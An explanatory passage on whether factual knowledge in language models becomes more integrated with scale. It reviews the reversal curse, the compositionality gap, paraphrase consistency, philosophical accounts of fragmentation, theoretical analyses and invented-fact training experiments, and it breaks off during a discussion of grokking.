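# Whether factual knowledge in language models becomes more integrated with scale

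## What integrated knowledge is and how failures of it are counted

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large body of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models. In learning to predict text, a model also learns many facts, and people use it much as they would a reference work. But whether it gives a particular fact can depend on how someone asks for it.

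For example, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, *The Reversal Curse*, 2023). This is a reversal failure, known in the literature as the reversal curse, in which a model can answer a question about a fact in the direction in which it learned the fact but not in the other.

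Other failures appear when a question needs two facts at once. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model needs to know that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked a range of models questions of this kind and found many cases in which a model gave both facts correctly when asked for each alone but got the combined answer wrong. This is a composition failure. Boyne is the bridge entity, the item that joins the two facts but is not named in the question.

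A model has paraphrase consistency if it gives the same answer to questions that differ only in wording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, give the example of a model that lacks it, completing "Homeland premiered on" with one answer and "Homeland originally aired on" with another.

Knowledge is integrated when a system stores or retrieves facts so that learning one also gives it access to the fact's converse, its combinations with other facts, and its rewordings. Knowledge is fragmented when the system can access facts only under some cues. Both are matters of degree, and a model's knowledge might well be integrated for capital cities but fragmented for the parents of actors.

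### The same distinction in philosophy

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing things from understanding a subject. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about what rain is or when it will stop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, whereas the things we try to understand are structured and interconnected. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig takes understanding to be a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information in a subject. Linda Zagzebski similarly takes it to be seeing how the pieces fit together, as Grimm summarizes her view in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge* (2006). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this grasp of a whole subject objectual understanding, as opposed to understanding why a particular thing happened.

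These accounts set a much higher standard than the tests on language models do. Someone who understands why a metal bar rusted has connected the rust with the moisture in the air. Turning "A is B" into "B is A" is a much smaller achievement, so a model could pass every test of reversal and rewording and still understand little. Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because it is hard to see how a system could grasp the connections within a subject while missing the simplest ones.

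The literature on fragmentation began with human beings. David Lewis reported in 1982 that he had once held three beliefs about Princeton that cannot all be true: that the railway ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person would behave. Asked for north, he points along the tracks when he is on the train and across the street when he is on Nassau Street. He acts on one sensible picture of the town in one place and a different sensible picture in the other, never as if he thought the town were geometrically impossible. Lewis wrote of his own beliefs, "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." Egan borrows an image from Seth Yalcin and compares such a person's beliefs to an atlas of several maps, where standard theories of belief assume a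 single map.

Two more of Egan's cases resemble what happens with language models. Lucille says "I don't know" when asked the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Both questions call for the same information, which she can recognise but not recall. In the other case, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, a man plays expert chess but gives his friends sincere and terrible advice about their own games. This case suggests that what a person can draw on varies with the task as well as with the time and place.

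Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, formalize fragmentation by representing one state of mind as a family of credence functions (assignments of degrees of belief), each tied to a condition in which the person has to choose. According to Egan, they also worry that the method becomes empty if the conditions are cut too finely, since it then merely lists what the person does. Similarly, calling a language model's knowledge fragmented explains something only if its failures follow a pattern, such as dependence on the order of the items in a question, that predicts how the model will do on new questions. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, objects that people can often put together two or three facts but fail at seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows of do not account for this. Success on two-fact questions therefore doesn't show that a language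 model can combine more facts.

Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that some ways of forming beliefs would make it better to keep those beliefs in compartments, however much processing power a mind had. His argument is about what is rational for a believer, not what training does to a language model. But it removes one easy reason for expecting larger models to have more integrated knowledge, which is the assumption that minds are fragmented only because their processing power is limited.

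### Size, training and thinking

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. Meta's downloadable Llama 3 models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge collection of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually occur more probable. Facts get into the parameters as a by-product. As Elazar and colleagues observe, nothing in the procedure directly rewards a model for treating a sentence and its rewording alike.

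Later training follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more selective set of model conversations, human ratings of answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. It can add facts, but it mainly changes how a model uses the facts it already has. Thinking is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, whether a user prompted it to or later training made it a habit. A latent answer is one given without any intermediate text. The difference matters a lot for composition. A model that thinks can write down "John Boyne" and then deal with his birth year as a separate, simpler question, while a model giving a latent answer has to get from the book to the year without writing down the author's name.

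Scale means either the number of parameters or the amount of pretraining data, and a developer can change one without the other. Adding parameters gives a model more room to store information from the training text and more computation for each word, but it does not add to that text. In practice, a company that replaces one commercial model with the next usually changes both, along with the training that follows pretraining, and often publishes no figures for any of them. A comparison between successive commercial models therefore shows the combined effect of these changes. Comparing the sizes within one family of released models comes nearer to isolating the effect of parameters, though even there the smaller and larger models do not always share the same training.

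### What to divide by

The compositionality gap, the usual measure for two-fact questions, is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it knows. Ofir Press and colleagues first measured it in 2022. The reason for counting this way is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions, and neither answers a question correctly unless it knows both facts.

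| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both component facts | 40 | 80 |
| Gives the right combined answer | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy on the 100 questions | 16% | 32% |
| Knows both facts but fails to combine them | 24 | 48 |
| Compositionality gap | 60% | 60% |

Model B's accuracy is twice model A's, but only because it knows more facts. When the models know both facts, they combine them equally often: 24 out of 40 times for model A and 48 out of 80 for model B, or 60% each. A raw count of failures would make model B look twice as bad, with 32 failures to model A's 16. It is easy to divide by the wrong number, too. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap in their text as a proportion of examples, which a reader could take to mean all examples, but they plot it as a proportion of only the examples where the model can solve every step.

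Even the right ratio can be misleading, because it covers different questions for each model. The 40 questions counted only for model B probably concern more obscure facts. Model B might combine 24 of the 40 pairs that model A also knew, a gap of 40%, but only 8 of the 40 new ones, a gap of 80%. The total would again be 32 out of 80, which hides the improvement on the pairs both models know. Comparing the models only on questions whose components both of them know avoids this problem.

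Grading errors also inflate gaps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) measured failures of composition in mathematics, where a model can do the steps of a problem but not the whole, and found them in 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model. A language model reviewed these cases and attributed 22–29% of them to faulty reference answers or to correct answers that the grading program could not read. Removing those cases lowered the range to 24–37% of families. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that grading errors affect the measured size of a gap more than the trend across models.

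For single facts, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate encoding from recall. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its training text. It can recall the fact if it can answer ordinary questions about it. Their test of encoding supplies a passage from Wikipedia up to the point where the answer would appear, and has the model either finish the sentence or answer a question placed there. For recall they ask four questions with no passage. Two are direct (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two are reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?), each in two wordings. A model answers every question eight times, and its grade on a question q is

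g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. The fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known only if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four questions.

The authors chose this asymmetry deliberately, reasoning that one reproduction is enough to show storage, while real knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. The asymmetry widens the gap between the two scores. If a model passed each task for 90% of facts, and passes and failures were independent, it would be scored as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Passes on the same fact are surely correlated, so the true effect is smaller, but part of any gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rule.

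Elazar and colleagues measure paraphrase consistency by pairing up the different wordings of a fact and counting the share of pairs that get the same answer. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, so if one answer differs from seven matching ones, the score is 75%. The score does not depend on whether the answers are correct. A dummy program that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact was perfectly consistent and right about 23% of the time. BERT-large, an early Google model, was more consistent on facts that it got right under at least one wording (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%). If a model got more facts right under at least one wording, its overall score would therefore rise even if its consistency within each group stayed the same.

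### More text states more of the answers

The most serious difficulty in interpreting a trend is that the training text changes from model to model. Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 struggled to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because few texts put the parent before the celebrity. If they are right, a developer who gathers ten times as much text will also gather more sentences that name the parent first, and the next model will answer more reverse questions even if it is no better at inferring the reverse of a fact. Their own paper contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", so any later model trained on the paper has had the fact in that order in its training text. They add that both orders of a fact often occur in the same document, and they call their conclusions from real celebrities tentative because they do not know what GPT-4's training text contained.

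Combined questions have the same problem. An article about a film may give the director's birth year, and a model that has seen the film and the year together can answer without recalling who the director is. Training on more text gives a model more of these shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without combining the separate facts.

Training larger models on the same text removes only part of the confound. A larger model retains more of its training text (Calderon and colleagues found that size alone increases what a model encodes), and what it newly retains may include a converse or a combination that the text stated only once or twice. Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem because the researcher writes every sentence in which the fact occurs, but they present the facts to the model in an unnatural way.

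### Three claims a trend could support

If scores on reversed, combined and reworded questions rise as models grow, the most modest conclusion is that larger models store more facts. Plain accuracy and tests of encoding can both support that conclusion. A printed encyclopaedia improves in the same sense when its publisher adds entries without adding cross-references.

A stronger claim is that larger models are more likely, given the facts they know, to state the converse, combine facts, and give the same answer when a question is reworded. This is what "more integrated" should mean. Testing it requires ratios like those in the worked example, computed over the same questions, and some check on what the training text stated outright.

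A stronger claim is that all the answers come from one shared store. A system of that kind would have a unified world model, a single connected body of knowledge from which it draws everything it says about a subject. Good scores alone cannot establish this, because a model that had separately memorised each fact, its converse and the popular combinations would do just as well on the test. Bad scores cannot refute it either. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes the view that a thinker's beliefs are divided into separate states from an alternative account, on which access to beliefs is limited by how the thinker processes representations. On the second account, a single store could still produce Lucille's "I don't know". Deciding between the two for a language model requires examining its internal workings, or altering one stored fact and seeing which other answers change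 with it.

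## What theory predicts about storing and combining facts

Researchers have worked out how learning to predict the next word changes the parameters of very simple models. Their results give reasons to expect some failures to persist at any size and others to shrink as models grow.

### Why next-word training stores a direction

Suppose the training text contains "Alice's husband is Bob" and nothing else about the couple. Training on this sentence raises p(b | a), the probability of "Bob" given "Alice's husband is", but never requires the model to predict Alice from Bob. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that this training therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of p(a | b).

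Bayes' rule does connect the two: p(a | b) = p(b | a) p(a) / p(b). Someone who knew the three quantities on the right could calculate the one on the left. But a language model answers a question by running the words through its parameters, not by doing this calculation, so it will answer "Alice" only if the parameters already lead from "Bob" and "wife" to "Alice".

Lv and colleagues changed the training task but kept the facts the same. They taught descriptions of invented people to GLM, a family of models that can be trained either to predict the next word or to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. When asked to name the person who fitted a description, the 2-billion-parameter and 10-billion-parameter models both scored 0% after next-word training, so the larger size didn't help. After training on blanks, they scored 88% and 74%.

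### A theorem about reversal

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that this failure has to occur in a small model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the processing of one word draw on other words. The model in the proof has one layer, and its questions consist of two symbols, an entity and a relation, such as "Alice, husband". Attention weighs the two equally, so the score of a possible answer y to the question (s, r) is

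score(y) = ½ (W[y, s] + W[y, r]),

where W is a table of numbers that holds everything the model learns. The authors represent "wife" as the exact negative of "husband", so its column in the table is the "husband" column with the signs flipped.

Many tables would give the right answers to the forward questions. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts parameters in small steps that reduce the error. In this model, it tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score each right answer above the wrong ones by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few patterns account for the whole table. The table below gives the proof's solution for two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. Each number is the amount that the symbol at the top of the column adds to the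 score of the answer at the left of the row.

| Answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model finds Alice's husband by adding the "Alice" and "husband" columns, which gives Bob a score of 9 and everyone else −3. For Bob's wife, it subtracts the "husband" column from the "Bob" column, which gives Alice and Carol 2 each and Bob and Dan −2 each. These scores narrow the answer to the two women but don't distinguish between them.

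The entries that could break the tie are in the top two rows of Bob's and Dan's columns, and training leaves them at zero. No forward question uses those columns, so nonzero entries there would raise the norm without improving any answer the model trains on. The theorem extends this result to any set of two or more couples.

The remedy that gives the paper its title is to add sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Training then uses Bob's column, which changes which table has the smallest norm. Apart from terms that all couples share, the part of the norm that concerns who is married to whom depends on four numbers: the links from Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, Bob to Bob, and Bob to Alice (g). If the first three equal 1, this part is √(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|), which is about 2.24 when g is 0 but only 2 when g is 1. With forward facts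 alone, it is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is 0. The paper proves that g ends up above zero in the full problem, so for Bob, Alice scores higher than Carol.

The proof assumes that attention is fixed, that each name is a single symbol unrelated to the others, and that the best table is unique. It also makes "wife" the opposite of "husband", which a real model would have to learn, yet the model still fails the reverse question. The only requirement on model size is that the layer's inner width be at least the length of the vectors that represent the symbols, and extra width changes nothing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect wider models to reverse facts better, although it doesn't cover models with more than one layer.

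Ma and colleagues also tried the remedy on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using 100 randomly matched pairs of names. Reverse accuracy was near zero when the model was trained on forward facts alone, and adding the sentences raised it to about 50%. The plain form, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work, so they had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which trains the model to answer "wife" questions with the right name. Accuracy was nearly 100% for names one token long (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads as one unit) and 10% for names of three tokens. This suggests that the theory, which treats each name as a single symbol, fits best when real names are short.

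### Why models that fill in blanks do better

Masked diffusion models learn by restoring randomly hidden words and write by filling in blanks in any order. They show much weaker reversal failures than next-word models, which is usually attributed to their seeing the words on both sides of a blank. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. Hiding "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob" teaches a model to recover Alice from Bob only when the blank is to the left of Bob, but in the question "Bob's wife is ___" the blank is to the right.

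In their one-layer model, Bob contributes α × Y to the score of Alice. Y is the stored link from Bob to Alice, which is the same wherever the words appear, and α is the attention that the blank gives to Bob, which depends on position. Training with Alice hidden strengthens Y. The reverse question uses the same Y, so the model also gets better at answering it, as long as α doesn't vanish when the order changes. For the most common way of encoding position, they prove that the attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average, under a statistical assumption that they don't claim holds in practical models.

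In the table of couples, Y is the number in Alice's row and Bob's column. Next-word training leaves it at zero, while blank-filling trains it directly. So the two analyses agree on what is missing, though they use different models.

Experiments by Jeon and colleagues support this account. They trained one-layer models on pairs of symbols in one order only. The masked models answered 34–56% of reverse questions correctly, and the next-word models answered none. Switching to a position encoding that preserves the correlation perfectly raised the masked models' reverse accuracy to over 99% in the two settings they tried. With an encoding that mixes position into the stored link, accuracy fell to 12% and 28%.

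The analysis does not explain how a model learns which relations are inverses of each other. A model that reversed every link would often be wrong, since "Alice admires Bob" does not imply that Bob admires Alice. The advantage also does not come from size. Next-word transformers are still the dominant kind of language model, and making them larger does not turn them into the other kind.

### The order of the layers

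Combining facts raises a different problem because a transformer's layers run in a fixed order. To give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* without first writing the author's name, a model has to retrieve John Boyne in one layer and his birth year in a later one. If the birth year is stored in an earlier layer, that layer has already run by the time the model retrieves Boyne.

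Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, estimate how much this should limit a model's ability to combine facts. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so about half of all combinations should still work. They treat this as a lower bound because a model may store some facts more than once. If each of the two facts were stored in two randomly chosen layers, a usable order would exist five times out of six. Longer chains would work much less often. With one copy of each fact, three facts would be in the right order one time in six, and four facts one time in 24.

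A success rate well below half on two-fact questions would therefore need another explanation. Balesni and colleagues found that forcing newly taught facts into the right order did not help.

An ordinary computer program could look up Bob's boss in a table and then look up the boss's best friend in the same table. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, argue that a transformer giving a latent answer can't reuse the first table, so it needs a second copy in its later layers. They trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on facts about invented people. The models could answer new two-step questions if each fact had already appeared in the same position in some other two-step question, but failed if one of the facts had only ever appeared on its own. More layers give a model more room for second copies,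 but on this evidence it makes a copy only when the training text uses the fact as a second step.

### Joining more than two facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how many training questions and layers a model needs as the number of facts to be combined grows. They trained GPT-2, a small transformer with 12 layers, from scratch on all the individual facts about a set of invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They also trained it on some of the questions that combine these facts and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results for 250 people and 10 relations. The third column gives the smallest number of combined questions they tried that brought accuracy above 80%. The last column gives the number of layers a cut-down model needed to get above 90%.

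| Facts joined | Possible questions | Questions needed in training | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 5 |

With 500 people and 20 relations, the number of questions the model needed rose from 20,000 to 200,000 and then to 2 million as the chains of facts grew longer. The paper calls this growth exponential, although it tested only three chain lengths. It also tried only one number of questions for two-fact chains, so the true minimum there may be lower. The share of possible questions that the model needed fell from 50% to 12.5% in the larger set, so it was not simply memorising answers.

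The cause seems to be the number of possible sequences of relations. With 20 relations there are 400 two-step sequences, 8,000 three-step sequences and 160,000 four-step sequences. In a test of this explanation, the four-fact questions used only one relation in each of the first two steps. The model then learned the task from 20,000 questions instead of 2 million, even though it still had to join four facts. Teaching shorter chains first also cut the number of questions needed for four facts, from 2 million to 100,000.

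Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same number of questions as the smallest version, though this result comes from single runs on the smaller set.

For depth, there is an argument as well as an experiment. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" the relations come before the name, and a transformer that reads from left to right has to process them without knowing whom the question is about. When it reaches the name, attention can carry over only so much of that work. The limit is 4LHdp bits, where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention units in each layer, d the width of the model and p the precision of its numbers in bits. In the worst case, telling apart all the chains that k relations can form takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

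L ≥ k / (8pdH).

For a model of fixed width, the minimum number of layers grows in proportion to k, the number of facts a question joins. The proof assumes that the name does not affect how the model distributes its attention. The bound is also extremely weak. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 attention heads per layer and 16-bit numbers, it would require a second layer only when a question joined more than about 1.2 million facts. The evidence that each extra fact requires about one extra layer comes from the experiment, in which Yao and colleagues also found traces of the bridge entities in successive layers.

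Large models have plenty of layers by this standard, so depth alone shouldn't stop them from joining two or three facts. The number of training examples they need is a more serious obstacle, because ordinary text rarely contains four-step questions. Released models do get worse as they have to join more facts. Three large models in *ImplicitHop* (2026) answered 37–64% of two-fact questions from memory without writing out any reasoning, but at most 12% of four-fact questions, although they had learned every fact.

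### Economy of storage

The best theoretical reason to expect integration is that it saves space. A world with N people and R relations has N × R single facts but N × R² answers to two-step questions. With a million people and 50 relations, there are 50 million facts and 2.5 billion two-step answers. A model that can combine facts doesn't need to store the two-step answers separately.

How many parameters a model saves by combining facts depends on how much each parameter can hold. Johnston and colleagues start from an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, though their own models stored about 1.6 for single facts. Picking out one person from a million takes about 20 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing every two-step answer would take about 25 billion parameters, while storing the single facts twice, as the layer order seems to require, would take about 1 billion. A model with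 5 billion parameters would therefore have to combine facts to answer all the questions.

A model short of capacity has a lot to gain from this, but training may not lead it to the better solution. When Johnston and colleagues gave each person four relations to others instead of 17, some of their smallest models used up their capacity memorising two-step answers. They had no room left to learn the single facts they needed to combine, so they kept relying on the memorised answers.

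A model with 100 billion parameters could memorise everything in this imaginary world, so it would not need to combine facts. The experiments offer some support for this. In most cases, the gap between performance on trained questions and on new ones grew with the number of parameters, and the authors suggest that the models may have used part of their capacity to memorise. But the largest model trained on the smallest set of people answered both kinds of question almost perfectly, so the trend may reverse at larger sizes.

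Spare capacity does not rule out integration either. The model in the reversal theorem has all the capacity it needs, yet gradient descent still learns the reverse links once the training data includes the identity sentences, which make this the simplest solution. Training can therefore favour simple solutions even when capacity is plentiful. But when the model trains on forward facts alone, the simplest solution leaves out the reverse links.

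The storage argument also assumes that the model must learn all 2.5 billion answers in training. Johnston and colleagues gave their models ten two-step questions for every fact, whereas real text contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations of its facts. If the text contained a million combinations, memorising them would take about 10 million parameters, so combining facts instead would save very little.

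### What this means for larger models

Theory gives more reason to expect scale to improve composition than reversal, and more reason to expect integration from more text than from more parameters. Extra layers leave room for longer chains and second copies of facts. With more text, more facts appear in both positions in a chain, and if the text grows faster than the number of parameters, capacity also becomes scarcer.

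Adding parameters without adding text has the opposite effect on capacity, and it did not reduce the number of examples GPT-2 needed. Extra width also has no benefit in the theory of reversal. If these results carry over to real models, larger models should get better at two-fact questions long before four-fact questions, and they should get better at reverse questions mainly where the training text states the converse or something close to it.

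## Experiments that teach models invented facts

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent dozens of celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*, so that no model could have been trained on facts about them before the experiment. They also wrote every sentence a model would see about her. If those sentences always put her name before the film, and the model can later name the film's director, it must have inferred the answer, since no text stated the fact in that order.

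Researchers can teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning it or by training it from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new text. It lets researchers test large commercial models, but the model learns the new facts after all the others, and from text in a very uniform style. Training from scratch gives researchers control over all of the model's training text, but it is so expensive that the models are usually tiny. With either method, researchers can train models of several sizes on the same text, which isolates the effect of parameter count.

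### Facts taught in one direction

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They taught the models 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders, with each fact in 30 wordings. The facts taught in both orders gave the models a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers then asked the models about the facts in new wordings.

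When trained on sentences that put the description first, the largest model named the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but gave the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When trained on sentences that put the name first, it gave the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% score is lower than the 96.7% score partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

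A model might learn something about the converse, but not enough to give the right answer. To check for this, the researchers compared the probability that the models gave to the right name with the probability they gave to a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of the 12 training runs, three at each size, and in 11 of them the right name was slightly less probable on average. There was no sign of improvement over a 500-fold range of sizes. A larger set of invented facts did not help, and neither did switching to Meta's Llama. Yet GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt. The models understand the sentence well enough, but training on it does not let them recall the converse.

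In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once in reverse order. Reversing every word would turn a name into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so they either kept names whole or cut the passage into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reversed their order. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions that two Llama-type models got right after fine-tuning on facts about invented celebrities.

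| Fine-tuning text | Name from description, 1.4 billion parameters | Name from description, 7 billion | Description from name, 1.4 billion | Description from name, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Also reversed, names kept whole | 85.0 | 89.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Also reversed in random chunks | 96.3 | 99.0 | 70.7 | 70.0 |

Changing the text helped much more than using five times as many parameters, which made little difference. The method also works only for the parts of the text it leaves intact. Keeping names whole teaches a model to produce names, but descriptions span many words and come out scrambled.

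Even when models are also trained on reversed text, what they can recall depends heavily on the cue. In another experiment, researchers trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, keeping names whole in the reversed copies. A model produced the right full name 99% of the time when given all six facts about a person, but never when given only the birth date. The name comes at the end of a reversed biography, so the researchers think the model ties it to all the earlier facts together and not to any one of them. When asked for only the last name, the same model was right 0.3% of the time, apparently because it needed to write the first name before the last.

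The gains were also much smaller for real people. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of ordinary text in both directions. Given a parent's name, the model named their celebrity child 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal direction only. When the models had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer, the scores were 10.4% and 3.9%.

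### Word order or ignorance of the relation

A model that can't name Bob's wife may not have learned that "wife" is the converse of "husband", or it may have learned this but be unable to retrieve Alice's name when given Bob's. To distinguish these explanations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about groups of made-up people. For most groups, the text gave both a relation and its converse, but for the test groups it gave only one, such as "A is the father of B".

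They then asked two kinds of question. "Who is the son of A?" goes from A to B, as the training sentence did, but answering it requires using the fact that father and son are converses. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence but goes from B to A. A model that couldn't connect the two relations should fail the first question, and one that depended on word order should fail the second.

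Under the best training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of the first kind of question correctly, and far fewer of the second. The gap was just as large for relations like "friend", which have no separate converse to learn. It almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef"). A diffusion model, which does not generate text from left to right, also showed almost no gap. These results suggest that word order causes the gap. They also agree with the reversal theorem, in which the model fails even though the converse relation is built in.

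The 95% score is slightly weaker evidence than it seems that the models understood the relations. Models trained on 2,000 groups reached that score for the people in their training text, but they failed almost completely when a prompt introduced two new people and asked for the converse, so they had not yet learned a general rule. Accuracy on new people depended on both the number of groups and the variety of the wording. With 10,000 groups, it was 95% when the training text contained ten versions of each description, but only 13.5% when it contained one.

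Accuracy on the memorised test people fell below 5% as the number of groups grew to 200,000, but adding layers to the model raised it substantially. Zhu and colleagues think the original model was too small to store so many names. More parameters helped the models retain facts, but training on text in both orders fixed the reversal failure. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the researchers did not test the gap between directions in a model pretrained on ordinary text.

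### Two facts taught separately

Balesni and colleagues ran the most careful fine-tuning test of composition. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps, to show the models how to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, they trained the models only on the separate facts, in 30 wordings each, and kept the combined questions for the test.

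They fine-tuned four models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at its release in 2024. All four learned the single facts perfectly and did well on the new combined questions when they could write out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance, so the compositionality gap was close to 100%.

The two open models, Llama and Qwen, allowed a finer check. Any progress towards the right city should have led them to assign it a higher probability than a city taken from another question. Throughout training, they assigned the two about equal probability. Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern for reversed names.

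Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure in Llama 3 8B, first by forcing the model to store the facts in the order its layers would use them. They trained only the lower layers, up to layer 12, on the marriages, and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Then they trained all the layers on the combined questions and repeated the whole cycle. The latent answers stayed close to chance, so the order was not the only obstacle.

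They next rewarded the model directly for working out the bridge entity. When a question mentioned Russ's spouse, the training pushed the output of layer 10 towards a representation of Hay. The model learned to do this for the questions it trained on, but not for new ones. The researchers point out that they rewarded the model only for finding Hay, not for using her to look up the birthplace.

Latent accuracy rose above zero when both facts were in the same training document, although unrelated text between them could lower it again. The model also had some success when the prompt contained both facts, mixed in with facts about ten other chains. Balesni and colleagues suspect that when Russ and Showing occur in one document, the model learns to predict Showing directly from Russ. That would be a shortcut, and ordinary text contains many like it.

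### Training from scratch on 100,000 people

GPT-4o is a large model, but it learned its invented facts in a brief fine-tuning run. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The pretraining text could include two-step statements about one group of people, such as the birthday of somebody's friend, but it gave only separate facts about the other group.

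After fine-tuning on both single and two-step questions, models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters answered 93–94% of the single questions about the second group correctly, but each answered just 1% of the two-step ones correctly.

The researchers next tried nine ways of adding text about the first group. Adding two-step statements that left the friend unnamed raised the smallest model's accuracy to 54–76% on two-step questions about people in the first group whose questions it had not seen in fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed at 2% when the researchers added only statements that named the friend. None of the additions raised accuracy above 2% for the second group. The model also failed to answer three-step questions about people in either group.

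Karmim and colleagues conclude that the two-step text creates associations with particular people, not a general ability to combine facts. The 54–76% may overstate the model's ability to combine facts, because the people in that test had already appeared in two-step statements during pretraining and the model may have remembered some of the answers.

Some of the added text lowered the models' accuracy on single facts about the second group, to 40% in one format. That drop would make two-step questions hard to answer. But a model of similar size with a Llama-style design still had 99% accuracy on the single facts after the same treatment, and its two-step accuracy was also 1%.

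These models are very small, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest of them. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would not change their conclusion, because extra parameters cannot supply examples that are missing from the text. Their argument is plausible, but the experiment covers only a sixfold range of sizes. It also can't show whether related facts in long, natural documents could substitute for the two-step statements.

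### Training for much longer

A model may need much more training to combine facts than to memorise them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They also included facts made by combining these, about seven for each original fact used in a combination. After roughly 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99% of the training data but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations.

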